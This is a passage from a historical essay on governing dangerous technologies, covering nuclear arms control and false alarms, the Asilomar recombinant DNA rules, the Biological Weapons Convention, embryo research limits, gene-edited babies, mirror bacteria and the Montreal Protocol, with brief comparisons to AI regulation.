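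The order of events helps to separate these explanations. In April 1982, with the freeze campaign at its height, Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In January 1984 he called publicly for better relations with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he cannot have caused this change of tone. The approaching election and the frightening events of 1983 are both possible causes. The agreement came only after Gorbachev made large concessions. Protest probably made it politically harder for Reagan to avoid talks, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted his terms.

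In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Reagan had first proposed this in 1981, and some of his advisers expected the Soviet Union to refuse. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

A total ban on one kind of missile is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a violation. The 1946 plan for international ownership of nuclear plants had relied on the same logic. The two governments exchanged lists of every missile and base. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them, and could return to former bases at short notice. For thirteen years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, because it still made a permitted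 missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

These arrangements required the Soviet government to let in foreign inspectors, which Stalin had always refused to do. They covered only missiles, which are large and hard to hide, and let both sides keep the warheads, which are small and have secret designs. The treaty lapsed in 2019.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,000 in the mid-2020s. The INF Treaty accounts for only a small part of that fall. Most of the fall came as the Cold War was ending and in the years after, when both governments had less use for the weapons.

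### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships chased a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

In the popular story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed the consent of two other officers to fire. One agreed, and the other, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells this version but adds that the details are disputed. Thomas Blanton, who directed a research archive in Washington, told reporters that Arkhipov "saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* gives a fuller quotation, in which Blanton introduced the line as a sound bite.

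In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, remembers temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting from bad air. He says Savitsky could not reach Moscow, thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In his account, which does not describe a vote, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

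Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave a different account, published by the National Security Archive (2022). He said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and according to Peace News, Orlov and two other crew members all said the order came before the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov did not mention his own part in his only known public account.

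Arkhipov probably helped calm a captain who was close to a terrible mistake, but the accounts do not establish that he vetoed a launch. Even after a nuclear explosion at sea, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would still have had to decide what to do next.

### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on the way. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on it. Satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

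The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Many accounts mistakenly say that a technician loaded the wrong training tape.

During one false alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that it was a mistake. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the alarm to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because a display that night showed 2,020 missiles, much closer to Brzezinski's number than the 1,400 in November.

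A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the June alert. NORAD tested its connection to other command centres by constantly sending them messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), has reconstructed what happened that night. At 2.25 a.m. the bomber command's screen showed two missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2.27 bomber crews were starting their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2.28, but an airborne command post still took off in the Pacific at 2.51, and the bomber command stayed on alert until 2.58. The same fault set off another alert three days later.

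Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms but said "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers kept following procedures designed for an attack even though they had data showing there was none. No missile came close to launching, and the crews could simply turn off their engines. But the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same alarm might have caused a more dangerous reaction during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

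### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and US-Soviet relations were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated against a real attack, and many accounts conclude that Petrov prevented a nuclear war.

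Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Petrov had no power to launch anything. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it.
- He did not keep the alarm to himself, as some accounts claim. He told his superiors that he thought it was false.
- The Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. A warning alone could at most have led to a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to receive a launch order.

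The preliminary command would still have been dangerous. Chatham House suggests that Petrov's judgement may have prevented it, when Soviet leaders were already worried about a surprise attack. He made a good decision under pressure, but even if he hadn't, a war would have begun only if several other people had also made bad decisions.

### Deterrence, the taboo and luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that a state that attacks another nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return. Deterrence fits relations between the United States and the Soviet Union fairly well, but it does not explain why nuclear states have also held back against countries that could not retaliate, as the United States did in Vietnam and Britain did in its 1982 war with Argentina.

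The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains this with the nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons is wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she traces it through American records of the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. Early on, some leaders saw the taboo mainly as an obstacle, and in 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to find a way to remove it. Officials worried about public opinion and allies, and over time more of them came to regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Tannenwald largely credits anti-nuclear movements for this change.

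Records of private discussions are good evidence of officials' motives, because officials had less reason to pretend in private. But the officials also mentioned practical problems, such as a lack of suitable targets in Vietnam and the risk of drawing the Soviet Union or China into the war. When a leader had both moral and practical reasons to hold back, it is hard to tell which decided the matter. The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians in an imagined war, if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

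Neither deterrence nor the taboo against using nuclear weapons offers much protection against a false alarm. An officer who believes enemy missiles are already in the air may think deterrence has failed and retaliation is justified. Luck must be part of the reason nuclear war was avoided, particularly on the submarine B-59, where an exhausted captain had no contact with Moscow.

### Dahl's guardians

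In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Robert Dahl argued that Americans had handed nuclear policy to a small group of guardians. Presidents, officers and strategists made the important choices, and voters barely knew what those choices were. Dahl accepted that most citizens lacked the knowledge to judge nuclear strategy, but he denied that experts knew enough to justify ruling in their place.

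Dahl argued that even the best strategists relied on untested theories about how leaders would behave in a nuclear war, since nobody had fought one in which both sides used nuclear weapons. He also argued that how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill, and how much danger it should accept for itself, are moral questions, and that training in physics or military planning does not make someone better at answering them. He wanted to improve the public's knowledge instead, partly through groups of ordinary citizens chosen at random to study an issue in depth.

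Events before 1985 only partly support his description. Public protest contributed to the test ban, which two-thirds of the Senate had to approve, and Sweden's parliament debated for years whether to build a bomb. But there was time to debate those decisions. In June 1980 a duty officer could, on his own authority, order bomber crews to start their engines, and Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Citizens cannot take part in a decision made that quickly. They could have had a say beforehand in whether to keep missiles ready to launch on a warning, but American officials settled that question largely in secret.

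## Genetic engineering, germ weapons and embryo research since 1972

Nuclear inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a power station, but there is much less to count in biology because living things copy themselves. Bacteria that divide every half-hour could, with enough food, grow from a milligram to a kilogram in ten hours. The same steel tank can also produce either a vaccine or a weapon. Since 1972, efforts to limit biology have relied on scientists' own restraint, a treaty without inspections, national laws and a near-worldwide rejection of cloned and gene-edited children.

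### The 1974 moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment in early 1972. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), many of the people entering the field were chemists who had never learned to handle germs safely.

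The work soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different species would stick together. Another participant said that they could now join any DNA they liked. The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Those who attended agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

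In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, for example inside bacteria. The committee disagreed about a much larger group of experiments using other animal DNA, and asked only that scientists not undertake them lightly. Its members admitted that they were judging a potential risk with little data.

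The committee could not punish anyone, but scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that the eleven people who signed the letter included many leaders of a small field, and that Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the same experiments. Peterson also describes a company that enclosed a notice with its enzymes forbidding customers to use them for this work. The request was also easier to accept than Szilárd's in 1939, because Berg's committee asked biologists to wait for a conference early the next year, whereas Szilárd had wanted physicists to keep discoveries secret indefinitely.

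### Matching precautions to risk

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a meeting centre on the California coast. The 153 participants were 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Some scientists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the pause would become a permanent ban. Others thought governments would impose a ban if scientists appeared careless.

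They settled the argument by dividing experiments by risk and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. The table gives examples from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Each level adds to the precautions listed above it.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
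| Low | Restricted access; no sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria | Putting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; filtered exhaust air | Giving a very virulent germ resistance to another antibiotic |

The participants agreed that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA containing toxin genes. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of any culture whose engineered DNA could make harmful products.

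The most original idea was to use weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory if spilled. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, later defined one grade of weakened *E. coli* as having no more than about a 1 in 100 million chance of survival. A ten-litre tank can hold around 10 trillion bacteria, so about 100,000 might survive if all escaped. The biologists therefore had good reason to limit volume as well as choose safer bacteria.

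The NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar levels in June 1976. Fredrickson, its director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were by then "losing their hold on the scientists". The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and other federal agencies adopted them too. Private companies did not have to comply, though most said they would.

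Within six months it was clear that the guidelines needed changing. Molecular biologists had drafted them without enough advice from experts on infectious disease, who knew that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for revision, and the NIH did not bring in new rules until January 1979. The restrictions then loosened quickly. About 80 per cent of studies used the standard strain, and in July 1981 the NIH exempted most of this work (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the rest of the rules voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

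Asilomar is a good example of scientists acting before they had proof of harm and changing the rules as they learned more. It is much weaker evidence that self-restraint can prevent a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be far less dangerous than people had feared and there would probably have been no disaster even without the pause.

### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore opened the conference by reminding participants that they were there to discuss laboratory hazards. Its scope did not include whether anyone should do the research at all, or how to stop governments using it to make weapons. The conference had a session on law and ethics, but it dealt with the experiments the scientists already wanted to do.

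The organisers also chose the participants largely through their own contacts. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He couldn't come and suggested a younger member, whom they turned down because they wanted senior scientists. Journalists could watch, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories. Vermeer counts the conference as a success partly because the public was present through the press, but sixteen reporters gave the public only a limited presence.

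The narrow agenda was practical, because the scientists agreed on precautions in four days and would almost certainly have failed to agree on the ethics of genetic engineering. But the questions they left out came up later. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA for weapons. It decided that a 1972 treaty already covered this, though the Soviet Union had by then been violating the treaty for years.

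### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's levels of physical containment. Some scientists objected, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings in June and July. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes high-school students opening the first by singing "This Land Is Your Land". At the second, the council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments in the city for three months, and it later extended the halt by another three months.

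The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan (1976) explained in a letter why he had not filled it with experts. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infections. Robert Dahl later proposed something similar for nuclear policy, but with citizens picked at random.

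The board could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from the universities. Members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. In December they recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The council made those recommendations law by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones that the NIH could not control. It required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria and banned anything riskier. Each institution had to include at least one outside resident on its safety committee and try to monitor whether bacteria were surviving in its workers' intestines. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

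Fredrickson thought a patchwork of local rules was one of the most serious threats to the research. In Cambridge, at least, the damage was small. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay at seven months. In 1980 the Swiss company Biogen announced plans to make recombinant products in the city, and the council revived the board to study manufacturing (McKibben 1980). Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance may even have helped, because companies knew what the city would require.

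Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) was more critical of the process. The group complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, and that the halt did not cover experiments already under way at lower levels of containment. It wanted a national halt until there were democratic procedures for deciding such questions, but that never happened. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Cambridge's local controls did become law, and Johnson mentions others, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that none did.

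The Cambridge board is the clearest case of democratic control in this part of the history. Ordinary residents learned enough in four months to write workable rules about a subject that scientists had considered too technical for them. The universities could not easily move, which gave the board an advantage that a national government would not have had.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Members promised never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, and to destroy what they had. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United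 States each had a veto.

The United States could accept such a weak treaty because President Richard Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that germ weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten powerful ones. The United States therefore had something to gain from a ban even if it could not check that everyone obeyed.

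The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded officials that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, and military money offered a way to rebuild genetics, which Stalin's government had suppressed. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union built a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines. Biopreparat and the related military sites eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of those involved assumed that the United States was cheating too, and without inspections neither side could easily prove otherwise.

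On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists thought this was plausible. American officials asked for an explanation in 1980, but the treaty gave them no right to visit.

The evidence came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city. The team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory, during the daytime, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April but on few other days around that time, a pattern that bad meat could not have produced.

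Governments learned about the wider programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. After British and American leaders learned of his account, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to stop the work. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, but foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories, so nobody outside the country can be sure how much of the work stopped.

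Inspections might have caught some of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq discovered that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. But Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors had powers that undefeated countries would probably not accept. Members of the treaty spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose company secrets and defensive research without catching determined cheats.

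Nearly 190 states now belong to the treaty. It has made germ weapons disreputable, which is probably why the Soviet Union kept its programme secret and why no government openly claims to have one. But it did not stop the Soviet programme, the largest ever built, even though the Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty.

### The Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF often leaves spare embryos, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow.

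Members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, and three of the sixteen opposed all embryo research. The majority proposed allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. These changes made 14 days a reasonable limit, but they didn't settle the moral question. Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days. She thought the public would accept research only if the law set a clear limit.

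The committee reported in 1984, and for a while Parliament seemed likely to reject its advice. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the politician Enoch Powell to ban the research completely. Opponents used procedural delays to stop the bill becoming law. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body and, with patients' groups, campaigned to explain how the research could help people with infertility or inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

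The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made breaking the 14-day limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories. The chair and at least half of the other members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, so laboratories have to satisfy people who do not share their interest in the work.

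Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) uses this story as one of its main precedents for democratic control of AI. Harding rejects the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, according to her publisher, Princeton University Press. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that Harding thinks this story resembles today's arguments about AI more than her other examples do, because people then also worried about corporate influence and what it means to be human. According to the Morning Star, she also argues that the Warnock rules took IVF out of party politics in Britain, while it remains a political target in the United States.

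Harding's account gets the process right. A lay chair led the inquiry, and elected politicians made the final decision, overturning their own earlier vote after five years of public argument. But calling the process "democratic" needs some qualification. Ministers chose the committee, and Chesterman says the leaders Harding credits are Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister. The Morning Star's reviewer complains that the "we" in Harding's book means official society, and that she never mentions trade unions.

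A bigger difficulty is that much less was at stake. Many people believed embryo research was gravely wrong, but an embryo kept for fifteen days could not endanger anyone outside the laboratory. A scientist who obeyed the law might lose a discovery to a foreign rival, as British researchers warned, but no government thought the limit would make it lose a war or a large share of the world economy. AI developers and the governments that support them believe they could lose both, so they have much stronger reasons to resist a limit or get around it. Chesterman adds that fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, which made it easier to decide what lay beyond it.

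Britain could also take eight years to get from Warnock's appointment to the Act, because scientists in 1990 still could not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. The example is therefore useful to people designing an AI regulator, but it provides little evidence about whether companies or states would accept one that made them give up a great deal.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

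In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Governments and scientific bodies almost immediately condemned the idea of cloning people, and dozens of countries banned it. They could not agree on a treaty, because some states would sign only if it also banned cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations settled for a declaration with no legal force.

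The British government thought its 1990 Act already covered cloning. In November 2001 a court ruled that it didn't, because the Act defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation and a clone is made without it. Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks, which shows how little support human cloning had.

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so any child born from it can pass the changes on. It became practical after 2012 with a tool called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 leading scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until they had solved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

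In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered a gene called CCR5 in twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. He had exposed the girls to unknown risks for a benefit they did not need. A third edited child was born the following year.

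Chinese health and science ministries had rules against implanting edited embryos, but the rules carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, after finding that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

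He was punished, but only after the children were born. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and did not stop him, which Vermeer counts as a failure of governance. The scientists who had agreed in 2015 on what was irresponsible had no procedure for reporting someone who ignored them. After 2018 they could not agree on what to call their position. Some wanted a formal global moratorium, while others thought one was unnecessary or would hinder useful research.

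### Rules or weak demand?

Cloning comes closest to a natural experiment on this question, because people are free to clone animals in many countries. A company in Texas charges about $50,000 to clone a dog. In 2016 an Argentine polo player helped win a major tournament riding six clones of the same mare. Animal cloning still fails often, but customers will pay for it and the industry has grown. Very few people want a cloned child, since infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, so the bans on human cloning have probably deterred only a few publicity-seeking doctors.

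The 14-day limit faced no pressure for its first quarter-century. Then, in 2016, teams in Cambridge, England, and New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped. The British team would have broken the law by going on. The New York team faced no national law of this kind but stopped anyway, because scientists there were used to the limit and would have had trouble with their universities and journals if they had ignored it. This is good evidence that a rule can change behaviour beyond the reach of the law, though the scientists gave up little by obeying. Now that longer experiments look possible, scientists have more reason to want the limit changed. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days.

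The United States gave up biological weapons when its leaders decided they weren't worth having. The Soviet Union thought they were, and violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. The treaty made little difference to either decision, though it may have discouraged smaller states that had less to gain from the weapons and more to lose if they were caught.

Demand for edited children may also be growing. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited disease. That year three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on the use of embryo editing. In most cases parents can already avoid passing on a disease by having a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Companies could have many more customers if they offered taller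 or cleverer children instead and the editing worked.

Rules have therefore worked best where few people wanted to break them, and they help keep that number small. A scientist who cannot publish the work, win a grant or keep a job has little reason to begin it, and investors tend to avoid a product that no country will let them sell. But none of these rules has yet stopped a government or a large industry that badly wanted what the rule forbade.

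### The warning about mirror bacteria

The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed parts, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of both, and some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against one. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and kill on an enormous scale. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade, and they asked funders not to support the work unless strong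 evidence showed it would be safe.

Some authors had a stake in the research they wanted to stop. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group also included experts on immunity, infection and ecology, fields missing from the group of molecular biologists who wrote the first recombinant DNA rules.

Critics replied that the danger is speculative, since a mirror bacterium might starve because the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty. In 1974 scientists could plan to learn more by doing safer experiments first, but that would be a poor way to find out whether a mirror bacterium can survive outdoors.

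In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, and many of those discussing synthetic life agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a new body funded by philanthropists, helped to organise conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

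Scientists readily agree about the final step, making a mirror bacterium, because nobody can do it yet or has one to sell, but they disagree about how much of the earlier work to allow. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists want to produce those drugs more cheaply by building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. The mirror ribosome would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make.

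## Ozone-depleting chemicals and encryption software, 1974 to 2000

The limits on cloning and embryo research mostly forbade things few people wanted to do. In the late twentieth century, governments also tried to restrict two products with large and growing markets. Nearly every country stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but had largely given up by 2000.

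### From spray cans to the ozone hole

CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so from the 1930s manufacturers used them to replace more dangerous gases. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can repeat the process many thousands of times. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

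Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and the chemical industry called the idea unproven. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols anyway. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978. These bans were easy because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or cheap propellants such as butane. But most of Europe did not follow, and CFC use in foam, car air conditioners and electronics factories kept growing. Scientists also became less worried for a time. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

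In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred units is a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. No model had predicted such a loss. Scientists suspected chlorine, but the decisive aircraft measurements came too late for the treaty negotiations, and the diplomats had agreed not to discuss the ozone hole. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the cause of the hole was still uncertain.

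### Staged cuts and payments

The first version of the Montreal Protocol modestly froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent by 1993 and 50 per cent by 1998. Members agreed to review the science at least every four years. They could speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone without further ratification, although adding a new chemical still required it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) has separate articles for each class of chemical, most recently hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The protocol partly addressed Collingridge's dilemma, because governments could start with a cut that industry could manage and go further as the evidence improved.

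Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid their extra costs through projects run by the World Bank and United Nations agencies, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. China and India had not joined the treaty in 1987. Donors offered $160 million for the fund's first three years, plus up to $80 million more if those two countries joined. Both had joined by 1992. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to its Ozone Secretariat, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

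### How the trade ban worked

The treaty also penalized countries for staying outside it. The original *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of products containing them. The treaty also discouraged members from selling CFCs to non-members. A country's official consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members (rule printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would still have all 100 counted against its shrinking limit.

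Suppose a country makes refrigerators. Switching to other chemicals would cost it $30 million a year, and its own cuts would spare its people $10 million a year in harm from ultraviolet light. It is $20 million a year better off outside the treaty, where it still benefits from everyone else's cuts. Now suppose it earns $50 million a year from refrigerator exports, and members refuse to buy refrigerators containing CFCs from outsiders. If members buy 20 per cent of its exports, it loses $10 million in sales by staying out, and it still stays out. If they buy 60 per cent, it loses $30 million, so it joins. The tipping point is 40 per cent, and each new member brings other countries closer to theirs. If the fund pays $15 million of the switching cost, the tipping point falls to 10 per cent.

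A threat to ban trade is also more credible than many other threats, because the members' own manufacturers gain when a ban keeps out cheaper competitors. The ban was meant to make countries cut CFCs whether or not they joined the treaty, so members could exempt an outsider that followed the rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* lists a 1992 decision applying this exemption to Colombia.

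The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from the effect of the money. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. China and India had big home markets to supply and refused to join until they were offered money. The ban was probably most useful as a threat, and there is no country left to use it against now that every country has ratified the treaty.

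### The illegal CFC-11

The treaty required all countries to end ordinary production of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production figures, and none reported making any CFC-11 after that. But in May 2018 the American scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues showed that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, so somebody was almost certainly making new CFC-11.

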